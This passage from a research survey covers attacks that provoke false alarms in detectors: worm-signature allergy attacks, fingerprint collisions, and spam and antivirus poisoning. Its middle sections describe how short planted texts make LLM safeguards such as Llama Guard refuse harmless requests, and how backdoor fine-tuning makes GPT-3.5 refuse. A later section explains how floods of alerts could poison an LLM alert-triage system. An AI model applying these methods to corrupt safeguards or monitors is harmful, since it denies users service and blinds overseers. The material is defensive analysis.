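The obvious precaution is to compare each new signature with stored normal traffic and discard it if it matches. However, the stored traffic may be out of date. If a website has added a page since the defender recorded the traffic, a signature that blocks requests for that page will pass the check. In experiments with Polygraph and a similar system called Hamsa, later allergy attacks that defeated this precaution would have blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com.

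Using newer traffic also gives a worm's author the chance to plant the worm's own strings in it, which is why Polygraph's designers recommended old recordings. Even old recordings do not rule out a correlated outlier attack. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can plant the ten extra strings in normal traffic long before finding a vulnerability for the worm to exploit.

### False alarms without poisoning

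In 2010, Barreno and colleagues found few attacks in which someone who couldn't influence a system's training caused false alarms in its learning component. They suspected that such attackers had easier ways to deny service. Their hypothetical example was a system that blocks any machine when it detects an intrusion from that machine's address. An attacker could send an obvious intrusion with the forged address of an innocent machine, and the system would block that machine.

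Systems that look for banned pictures are open to a related attack. They compare uploads with a list of fingerprints, short codes calculated from known banned images. An ordinary digital fingerprint would change completely if someone altered a single pixel, so these systems use a kind that stays almost the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. This tolerance also helps an attacker, because small changes to a harmless picture shift its fingerprint only slightly. An attacker who can calculate fingerprints can keep the changes that bring the picture's fingerprint closer to a banned image's until they match. The picture still looks harmless to a person, but the system flags anyone who uploads it.

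The attacker needs a copy of the matching program and either a fingerprint from the list or a banned image from which to calculate one. A reviewer who looks at the picture will see that the match is false, and a second, secret fingerprint method would probably not report a match. An attacker could still send enough such pictures to keep the reviewers busy.

Language models have made it more practical to provoke false alarms without poisoning, because their safeguards read text that may come from several sources. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) looked for short texts that make a safeguard refuse any harmless request they accompany. They tested both Llama Guard, a separate model from Meta that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which are trained to refuse harmful requests themselves.

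In this scenario, the victim uses a program that adds a fixed template to each request before sending it to the language model. The attacker hides the text in that template, either by exploiting a flaw in the program or by persuading the victim to download a doctored template. From then on, the safeguard rejects most of the victim's requests.

To find the text, the researchers start with an openly harmful request that the safeguard already flags. A search program repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of it and keeps versions that still cause refusals but are shorter and less similar in meaning to the original. If the program has full access to the safeguard's internal numbers, it can calculate which replacements are promising. Otherwise, it has to try random changes and observe the responses.

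| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Requests blocked, text at the end | Requests blocked, text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Responses only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Responses only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

The test requests, which the search program had not seen before, included general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The text that made Llama Guard 3 block 98.8% of requests was about 40 characters long. When the researchers allowed only English words and banned a list of toxic ones, the text was about 49 characters long and Llama Guard 3 still blocked 97.6% of requests. Short requests were easier to block than long ones, probably because the added text made up more of the safeguard's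 input.

Llama Guard became more vulnerable with each version, most clearly when the text was inserted at a random position. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had paid too little attention to provoked false alarms. Text that worked on Llama Guard 3 also made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons better about meaningless text, but they didn't test this explanation. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the block rates may not apply to safeguards in 2026.

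The attack requires access to the victim's template, and an attacker with that access could instead crash the program. Refusals are less conspicuous than a crash because they appear to come from the language model's provider. Zhang and colleagues also mention agents, language models that use other software to carry out tasks. An attacker who has compromised one component of an agent may be able to alter what the model reads.

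The researchers also tried poisoning GPT-3.5. After they fine-tuned it on ten harmless requests, each followed by a refusal, it refused 57.4% of harmless requests. In a backdoor version with 20 examples, it learned to refuse only when an innocuous instruction came first, and it refused 77.8% of requests that followed that instruction. Under the same attacks, GPT-4o refused only 2.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

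### Making the detector less sensitive

An operator who faces too many false alarms can raise the detector's alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more harmful inputs. Suppose harmless inputs score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2, the detector flags 2.3% of harmless inputs and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. An attacker then sends harmless decoys that score 3 on average, with the same spread, until they make up a tenth of all harmless inputs. The detector flags 84% of the decoys, and its overall false-alarm rate rises to 10.5%.

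To bring the false alarm rate back to 2.3%, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 3.7, and the detector then misses 40% of harmful inputs. The attacker causes this without disguising any harmful inputs or altering the training data.

Nelson and colleagues had a similar problem with their other defence for SpamBayes, which chooses new thresholds after every retraining. It trains the filter on half of the mail, scores the other half, and sets the thresholds where they best separate spam from legitimate messages. They hoped this would work because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both kinds of mail, so spam might still score higher.

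With the defence, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, and it labelled only a moderate share "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox. Users who read their "unsure" messages to avoid losing legitimate ones would see nearly all the spam. A spammer who had hoped they would switch the filter off would therefore get much the same result.

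RONI can cause misses in another way. Barreno and colleagues warn that it may reject a new type of spam that a user has correctly labelled, if the new messages resemble legitimate mail more than earlier spam. A spammer could exploit this by writing advertisements in the vocabulary of ordinary correspondence. Training on these advertisements would make the filter more likely to block legitimate messages, so RONI would discard them from the training data, and the filter would not learn to block similar advertisements.

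Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences on language-model safeguards. One makes random changes to the text before the safeguard reads it, and the other adds text to counteract the attacker's. Both reduced the share of harmless requests that the attack blocked, but it still blocked at least 40% of them. Both also made the safeguards much worse when there was no attack, so that they caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones. These defences would therefore help an attacker who wanted harmful requests to get through more than they would help the victim of the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many refusals to inspect their templates by hand, which can remove the cause without weakening the safeguard.

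## Experiments with people who answer the alarms

An attacker who wants people to ignore a true alarm depends on how they react to earlier false ones. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less after false alarms, and they have looked for it in laboratories and air traffic control.

### Why most alarms are false already

Suppose a detector watches a million events, of which 100 are attacks. It catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. It then raises 100 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are false although nobody has interfered with it. As Axelsson (2000) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, this surprises people because they overlook how rare attacks are. The share of alarms that are true is

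*bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*],

where *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events it flags.

Because *b* is tiny, the result depends mainly on *f*. Axelsson imagines a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and flags one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are true. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%, but flagging one harmless event in 1,000 would lower it to 2%.

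An attacker can lower the share further by provoking alarms. The table gives the effect of 20 extra alarms a day at Axelsson's site.

| False alarms a day without an attacker | Share of alarms that are true | Share after 20 provoked alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 9% |
| 10 | 17% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The share falls most for the detector that people had the most reason to trust. To halve the share, the attacker has to double the total number of alarms, which takes three extra alarms a day in the first row and 102 in the last. An attacker who knows which kind of alarm the real attack will set off needs fewer, because they can provoke only that kind.

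Yang, Iyer and Wang counted 115 million alerts at one working security centre over four years, during which 11 attacks were known to have succeeded. That is about ten million alerts per successful attack, although a single attack can set off many alerts and some alerts may come from failed attempts.

Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore all alarms if only a low share were true, even when there were few enough to investigate. He cited advice from a 1948 source that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. But his evidence came from power stations, mills and ships, and he wrote that nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

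Later studies often use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, whereas Axelsson uses it for *f*. The detector that monitored a million events has a false alarm rate of 99% by the later definition and 1% by Axelsson's.

### Alarms that people can't check

Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms by threatening participants with electric shocks, in experiments described in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). Three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz distinguished the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. An attacker needs to change only the behaviour, because a guard who is afraid but does nothing will not stop the attack.

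Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, gave 138 students other work to do while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest responded to all alarms or to none. If students who match can't tell true alarms from false ones, they respond to 75% of true alarms when 75% of alarms are true, but to only 25% of true alarms when 25% are.

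Later experiments found a sharper reaction. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of each container of product. When it raised an alarm, they had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, and the students knew the figure for their group.

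When at least 70% of alarms were true, students responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Another 16 responded to some, usually at a rate slightly higher than the percentage of alarms that were true, and three responded to almost all.

Ignoring the alarms was the sensible choice here. If 10% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 90% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 10% of them is right only 82% of the time. The students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had missed a bad container or sent back a good one. Those who ignored alarms also had more time for the arithmetic.

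A missed intrusion usually costs much more than a needless investigation. If it costs 200 times as much, investigating every alarm is worthwhile as long as more than one in 201 is true. The detector with 100 true alarms and 9,999 false ones meets this condition, with about one in 101 true. An attacker who doubles the number of alarms by adding false ones reduces that to about one in 202. Ignoring every alarm then costs less than investigating them all, so the defenders could do what the attacker wants without making any error of judgement.

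Residents who hear a storm warning can't easily check it either. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), when a hazard has many false alarms, people become less likely over time to take precautions when warned about it.

### Alarms that people can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students inspect a container before deciding. The check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't do their arithmetic.

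The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the two groups with the fewest true alarms (10% and 30%), no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and only two ignored more than half. Most checked nearly every alarm, even though they kept finding false ones. When 90% of alarms were true, many students often responded without checking. Students accepted a 10% risk of sending back a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although the penalties were equal.

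Checking alarms took time from the other task. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. An attacker who provokes false alarms can use up people's working time even if they keep responding conscientiously.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, the check was more complicated and took longer, about 14 seconds. Only three students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth, participants had an additional task, and Manzey and colleagues report that the heavier workload affected how well being able to check the alarms prevented the cry-wolf effect. People seem willing to put up with a fairly slow check, but only if they have time for it.

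*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reports a test of how false alarms affect people's judgment of intrusion alarms. The researchers recruited volunteers through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer reviewed 50 simulated alarms and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. The alarms were about "impossible travel", such as one user logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A playbook listed typical travel times and other clues to harmless explanations, such as software that disguises a user's location.

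| | 25 of 50 alarms true | 7 of 50 alarms true |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms passed on (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

In Layman and Roden's experiment, the group that received more false alarms took 40% longer and escalated many more of them. One member explained that few alarms clearly warranted escalation, but that escalating more would keep a threat from going unnoticed. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught.

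That result is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than it may seem. The median rose slightly, but the mean fell by nine percentage points. There were so few volunteers that, by a rough calculation from the means and their spread, the true effect could be anything from a small improvement to a loss of about 20 points. The volunteers also had to open every alarm and had nothing else to do for the hour, so they could not stop looking at them. Layman and Roden note that in Sawyer and Hancock's 2018 study of phishing emails, people became worse at detecting them only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Many intrusion detectors have a similar share of false alarms.

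### Controllers with a radar screen

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities to see whether false alerts made controllers respond to true ones more slowly or not at all.

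Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts didn't miss or delay responses to true alerts more often, and aircraft there didn't come too close to each other more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

The controllers were professionals responding to real alerts, so the finding is more relevant to working life than one from an hour-long experiment in a university laboratory. But the researchers compared existing facilities and did not assign false-alert rates at random, so differences in traffic or staffing could have hidden an effect. The controllers could also see the aircraft on their screens and often recognised a conflict without help, whereas an analyst has no comparable view of an intruder and may learn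 of the break-in only from the alarm.

The share of false alerts can be much higher than 47% in aviation too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were a nuisance. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers wrongly ignored alerts that mattered. In a West African system, experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). With only two true alerts in that time, it would take decades to measure a change in how controllers respond to them.

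*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* argues for accepting more false alarms because missed events are harmful. In its experiment, an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task. Designers who follow this advice will make their detectors flag doubtful inputs, which makes it easier for attackers to provoke false alarms.

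### Analysts at work

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, where analysts monitor organisations' networks, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's figure for the share of alarms that were false at a single centre, and the analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent judged one in 100 investigated alerts to be a real threat, and another judged 50 in 200 to be legitimate.

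Analysts called many of these alarms "benign triggers", meaning that the detector correctly found what its rule describes but the activity was legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert such commands through web forms. Every sale therefore set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack would trigger it too. An attacker who learned of this could set off false alarms on purpose by buying the tables.

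Researchers disagree about whether analysts regard false alarms as a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which analysts did not, and suggest that the vague meaning of "false positive" explains some of the disagreement. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, suggest that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms, because seeing normal activity so often makes abnormal activity stand out. But in an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden describe, people who had practised on alarms of which 52% were true later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who had practised on alarms of which 12% were true.

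The interviews also give a reason analysts may pass on too many alarms. Companies that monitor other firms' networks fear looking incompetent or paying fines if they miss something, so their analysts report doubtful cases to the customer. A flood of alarms at such a company can therefore spread to its customers.

Some centres receive more alerts than people can check. The survey participants who reported over 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts, or more than 5,000 alerts per analyst a day. Checking 5,000 would take about 29 hours at 21 seconds each, the time Layman and Roden's slower group needed per alarm. Software combines and filters alerts before analysts see them, but one interviewee still said that nobody had time to review everything from a rule that fired constantly.

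Interviews are better for learning why analysts struggle than for measuring how many true alarms they miss. The researchers reached participants through senior managers, so people may be reluctant to admit that they leave alarms unread.

### When somebody plans the false alarms

The experiments and interviews suggest that people seldom ignore alarms if they can check them and have time to do so. This casts some doubt on the reasoning behind Rusert's RedHerring attack, which relies on moderators losing trust in a detector. A moderator can check the detector's alarm by reading the post, much as Manzey and colleagues' students could inspect a container. Moderators with enough time might keep checking, so an attacker might do better to overload them.

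Overload and distrust both leave true alarms unanswered, but an attacker would exploit them at different times. An overloaded analyst can return to normal once the flood of false alarms stops, so the attacker has to strike during it. Distrust could outlast the flood, which would let the attacker wait until the false alarms no longer aroused suspicion. An experiment could separate the two effects by exposing one group of analysts to a week of provoked alarms and no other group to any. A week after the alarms stopped, both groups would receive a true alarm, and their responses would be compared.

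None of the experiments described here used false alarms chosen to resemble a coming attack. Their false alarms came from ordinary causes or were part of a random mix. A planned flood could work better because the attacker can repeatedly provoke the same alarm that the real attack will set off, so that analysts get used to dismissing it. It could also work worse, because a sudden run of similar alarms may make analysts suspect an attack, and one new rule can filter out all the alarms if they share an obvious source. But if the rule is too broad, it will also hide the real attack.

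### Software that sorts the alerts

Only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning, and 18 thought that the first analysis of a possible attack needed a person. A language model can now do much of that work by reading an alert, looking up the user and machine involved, and either closing the case or passing it to an analyst. It doesn't tire, and it makes alarms easy to check, which kept the students from ignoring them.

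The base-rate arithmetic still applies to the alarms that such a system passes on. Suppose it receives the 100 true and 9,999 false alarms from the earlier example and passes on 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Analysts then see 595 alarms instead of 10,099, and 16% of them are true instead of 1%, but the system has closed five true alarms that no one looked at. If an attacker provokes another 10,000 false alarms and the system passes on 5% of those too, analysts see only 500 more. If the attacker finds a kind of false alarm that the system passes on half the time, analysts see 5,000 more, and less than 2% of the total is true.

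If the system learns from analysts' verdicts, a flood could also teach it to dismiss real attacks, much as correctly labelled spam can mislead a filter. Suppose one kind of alert has been a real attack in 20 of 100 cases, and the system sends analysts any kind of alert that has been real at least 5% of the time. An attacker sets off the same alert 400 times without doing harm, and analysts correctly dismiss it each time. The record now contains 20 real attacks in 500 alerts, or 4%, so after retraining the system closes these alerts itself. Analysts no longer see them, so they can't supply the verdicts that would correct the estimate.

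The operator could have analysts review a random sample of closed cases, but with a 2% sample, an attack that sets off a single alert has only a 2% chance of reaching a person. Counting repeated alerts from one source as a single case would do more to prevent the poisoning, because the attacker would then need 400 sources. A system that never learns from verdicts avoids this problem, but it still has to read user names, web addresses and other text that the attacker may have written to make a real attack look harmless.

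## Records from deployed systems

Deployed detectors make mistakes every day without being attacked, so a mistake is evidence of an attack only if something shows that somebody planned it. The people who report attacks also often have a stake in the matter. They may sell the product that failed or compete with the company they accuse.

### Spam padded with innocent words

Tygar's group at Berkeley collected spam containing quotations from Jane Austen and lists of rare words. An attacker could use such messages for a dictionary attack like the one Nelson and colleagues tried on SpamBayes.

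But the spammers may only have wanted to get their messages delivered. Adding innocent words to an advertisement can get it past a filter that has already finished training, because the filter counts those words in the message's favour. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) calls this a type I attack, and an attempt to make the filter block legitimate mail a type II attack. The same message can have both effects, even if the spammer intended only the first, if it reaches the inbox and the recipient then marks it as spam. Graham-Cumming describes tests from 2004 in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

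Padding spam with Austen's prose is consistent with trying to get it delivered, because most of its words also occur in legitimate mail. Rare words fit poisoning better, because they are the easiest to poison and help much less with delivery, since a filter like SpamBayes mostly ignores words it has never seen. However, random words also make every copy of a message different, which helps against filters that look for identical copies, and many spammers probably didn't know how the filters worked. A padded message without any advertisement or link would be better evidence of poisoning, because its sender would gain little from having it delivered.

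Experts disagreed about whether padding worked, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said padding defeated filters that learn word scores. Process Software, which sold a filter that learns word scores, said padding had little effect, though the company saw the tricks very often. The popularity of padding is therefore poor evidence that it succeeded.

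Graham-Cumming also had a stake, because he worked on a word-scoring filter called POPFile. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". In one of his own attacks, he needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages past a filter, or about 3,400 for each one delivered.

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can report a message in the spam folder as legitimate, and Google uses these reports to train its filter. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

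This first-hand account from the company defending the filter shows intent more clearly than the padded spam does, because mass reports that spam is legitimate have no obvious purpose except to change what the filter learns. Bursztein doesn't say how much the attempts changed the filter's decisions, so the account confirms only that attackers tried to poison it.

Unlike the attackers in the SpamBayes experiments, the spammers could label messages themselves. Suppose honest users report 2,000 copies of an advertisement as spam, and a spammer with 50 accounts reports 5,000 copies as legitimate. About 71% of the labels are then false. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. With a limit of two, the 50 accounts can supply only 100 false labels, or about 5% of the total, and the spammer would need 2,500 accounts to supply 5,000.

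How well a per-account limit works depends on how hard accounts are to get. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the producers were probably storing them so that they would look old and established by the time they were used. Meta found them while investigating fraud, but a spammer could use such a stock to get around the limit.

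Meta also reports that it filters the training data of its language models to exclude content from known influence operations and sources linked to espionage. It says it first documented this threat in 2025. The filtering is a precaution and doesn't establish that anyone has changed a model's behaviour in this way. Propaganda can also end up in training data because it is public, so finding it there would not prove that its writers meant to influence a model.

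Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in 2016 users taught it to write racist messages.

### Antivirus programs that flagged harmless files

The best-documented false-alarm attack hit Microsoft in 2013. Antivirus companies receive too many suspicious files for people to examine, so they share samples and use programs to write signatures for them. Many of the samples pass through VirusTotal, a service that lets anyone upload a file, checks it with many companies' scanners and shares the results.

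Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explain how somebody exploited this arrangement:

1. The attacker took harmless files, such as printer software, and inserted fragments of antivirus companies' own signatures into a part of each file that holds data such as icons.
2. The attacker uploaded the altered files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from.
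3. Many companies passed the files on to one another and wrote signatures for them.
4. Microsoft's system took the altered files for disguised malware and wrote signatures based on harmless code in them.
5. The original programs contained the same code, so Microsoft's scanner flagged them too.

Jia and Batchelder (2013) write in their conference summary, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, that on 7 March Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility. Hundreds of altered files had arrived the day before. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. The attack resembles the allergy attack on the worm blocker Autograph.

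The evidence of planning is strong. Fragments of several companies' signatures would not end up in printer software by accident, and Microsoft had never seen the altered files outside the sample exchange. The purpose is less certain. Batchelder and Jia describe finding weaknesses in the automation only as an "assumed goal". If that was the goal, the false alarms in March may have been a by-product of testing. Batchelder and Jia also warn that a later attack might target a chosen victim.

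The attacker also seems to have adapted. From late April, Microsoft received about 2,000 junk files, apparently designed to exploit signatures that identified a file by a short checksum. Different files can have the same checksum, so a signature written for a junk file could also match a harmless program. One junk file had the same checksum as VisualBoyAdvance, a program for playing old console games. Microsoft calls this an "almost" false alarm.

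Other companies found similar files. Most of their accounts come from a 2015 Reuters investigation, which iTnews republished as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), chief executive of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, gives his company's account in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*.

| Company | When | What it found | Whom it suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | About four years, until early 2013 | Waves of bad samples, usually four a year | Nobody named |
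| Kaspersky Lab | November 2012 | False alarms on the Steam, Mail.ru and QQ programs, after several dozen altered copies had arrived | An unknown third party |
| Microsoft | From March 2013 | Hundreds, later thousands, of altered files | Told its staff not to look for the culprit |
| Avast | Not stated | Altered network drivers in several language versions | Skilled malware writers having fun |

Two former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab itself carried out such attacks for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of them, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying the company's work. Researchers supposedly spent weeks or months at a time studying how rivals' scanners worked, to make the scanners flag important harmless files.

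Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the accusations and said it had never run a secret campaign of this kind. It acknowledged an open experiment in 2010, in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal. Reuters reports that the company told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and that up to 14 other companies had declared them dangerous within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab published the result to criticize companies that copied verdicts without examining the files.

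Its Russian competitor Dr.Web had run a similar test. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly altered harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at once, and half of the products flagged them a week later. An attacker therefore needed to fool only a few scanners, because other companies would spread the mistake.

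The case against Kaspersky Lab is much weaker than the evidence that somebody carried out the attacks. The two sources were anonymous and declined to describe any particular attack in detail. The method they described matches what Microsoft found, but Microsoft had presented its findings at a conference in 2013, so by 2015 the sources could have known the method without inside knowledge. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the attack on Microsoft. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked its rivals. The antivirus companies that met in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks couldn't identify the culprit. According to Eugene Kaspersky, they considered another antivirus company and a malware author learning how to avoid detection.

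### Complaints that get rivals suspended

Online marketplaces and social networks rely on their users to report bad behaviour, so people can provoke action against one another without knowing anything about machine learning. Bursztein expects attackers to abuse any such channel, and cites users of the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017.

Intent is clearest in a criminal case about Amazon's marketplace. Hadis Nuhanovic, a seller and consultant, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy and a tax offence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* reports that Amazon suspended a competitor because of a false intellectual property complaint he and others had filed. Two other defendants admitted conspiring to attack merchants and product listings, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two New Yorkers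 plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*. The case proves that a seller provoked a false accusation on purpose, but the prosecutors don't say whether a program or an employee decided on the suspension, so it doesn't prove that he fooled a learned detector.

*Dirty Dealing in the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace* (Dzieza, 2018) describes how a rival bought fake five-star reviews for a seller named Plansky, who reported them to Amazon as a precaution. Most of the reviews disappeared, but two weeks later Amazon accused Plansky of manipulating reviews, froze his funds and removed his listings. Schneier's *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* quotes another trick from the same article. Sellers set fire to a rival's product, post a photograph and claim it exploded, because Amazon is quick to suspend sellers over safety.

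On Facebook, the motive has often been political. Gleicher writes in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that in 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. He doesn't say how many of the critics lost their accounts. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports a similar operation in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party, that used Facebook's moderation tools against opposition figures. Meta is well placed to judge intent because it can see which accounts coordinate their complaints, but outsiders can't verify much of what it reports.

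Some accounts from 2026 rest on weaker evidence. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a seller on Amazon's British marketplace who blamed a competitor for a series of refund requests, one-star ratings and counterfeit complaints. Amazon reinstated the affected product but suspended the seller's whole account three days later. An Amazon representative suggested that the seller might instead have lacked the brand owner's permission to sell the product. The report does not establish which explanation is correct. It also quotes a consultant, Sebastian Joseph, who says that certain words in a review make Amazon's software suppress a listing. He inferred this from what happened to sellers, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

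A lawsuit filed in Florida in late 2026 accuses a publisher of dog books of paying someone to send Meta false copyright notices to get a rival's pages removed. According to Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, the contractor later offered to withdraw the notices and identify the client if the rival took its pages offline for 30 hours, so that the contractor could collect the fee. Messages making this offer, if they exist, would be unusually direct evidence of intent, but so far they are one side's allegation.

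Platforms also ban innocent people when no attacker is involved. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. A banned user may wrongly suspect a rival, or may blame faulty software for a ban that a rival provoked.

In all these cases, the attackers wanted to block a file, a seller or a critic, to damage a company's reputation, or to learn how a detector worked. None of the reports describes an attacker who provoked false alarms so that people would ignore a real one later.

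### The case that such attacks are rare

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies don't need learning methods designed to withstand attacks, because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of subtly altering the scan. A malware author can buy a tool that disguises programs from every antivirus scanner. The paper builds on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023), which drew attention to the gap between research and what attacks cost real attackers.

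In *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that the defendants paid more than $100,000 to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors, some of whom used their access to suspend competitors' accounts directly. This is simpler than provoking a detector into a false alarm. The indictment also alleges that insiders revealed how Amazon's algorithms worked, and that the consultants used this information to flood competitors' listings with fake negative reviews. Security researchers often assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and bribery is one way to get that knowledge.

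Raff and colleagues also looked for real attacks. They started from a public list of case studies kept by MITRE, an American research organisation, and added well-known papers that claimed to be realistic, which left eight cases. They looked specifically for poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the system, but none of the eight involved it. They add that Wang and colleagues, in a 2022 survey of poisoning research, didn't identify any real-life examples either.

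Their definition explains part of this result. They count an attack as adversarial only if the attacker uses machine learning to trick the victim's model, so they excluded cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. This definition may also exclude spammers who press a button in Gmail thousands of times and somebody who pastes signature fragments into printer software, though both are planned corruption. The sceptics have a good case that sophisticated attacks are rare, but it doesn't show how common simple poisoning is.

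They also offer a calculation. Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *p* the share of its predictions that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that a more robust model gives up. If every mistake costs the same, and attacks always succeed against the ordinary model and never against the robust one, the robust model is worthwhile only if

*z* < *A* × *p*.

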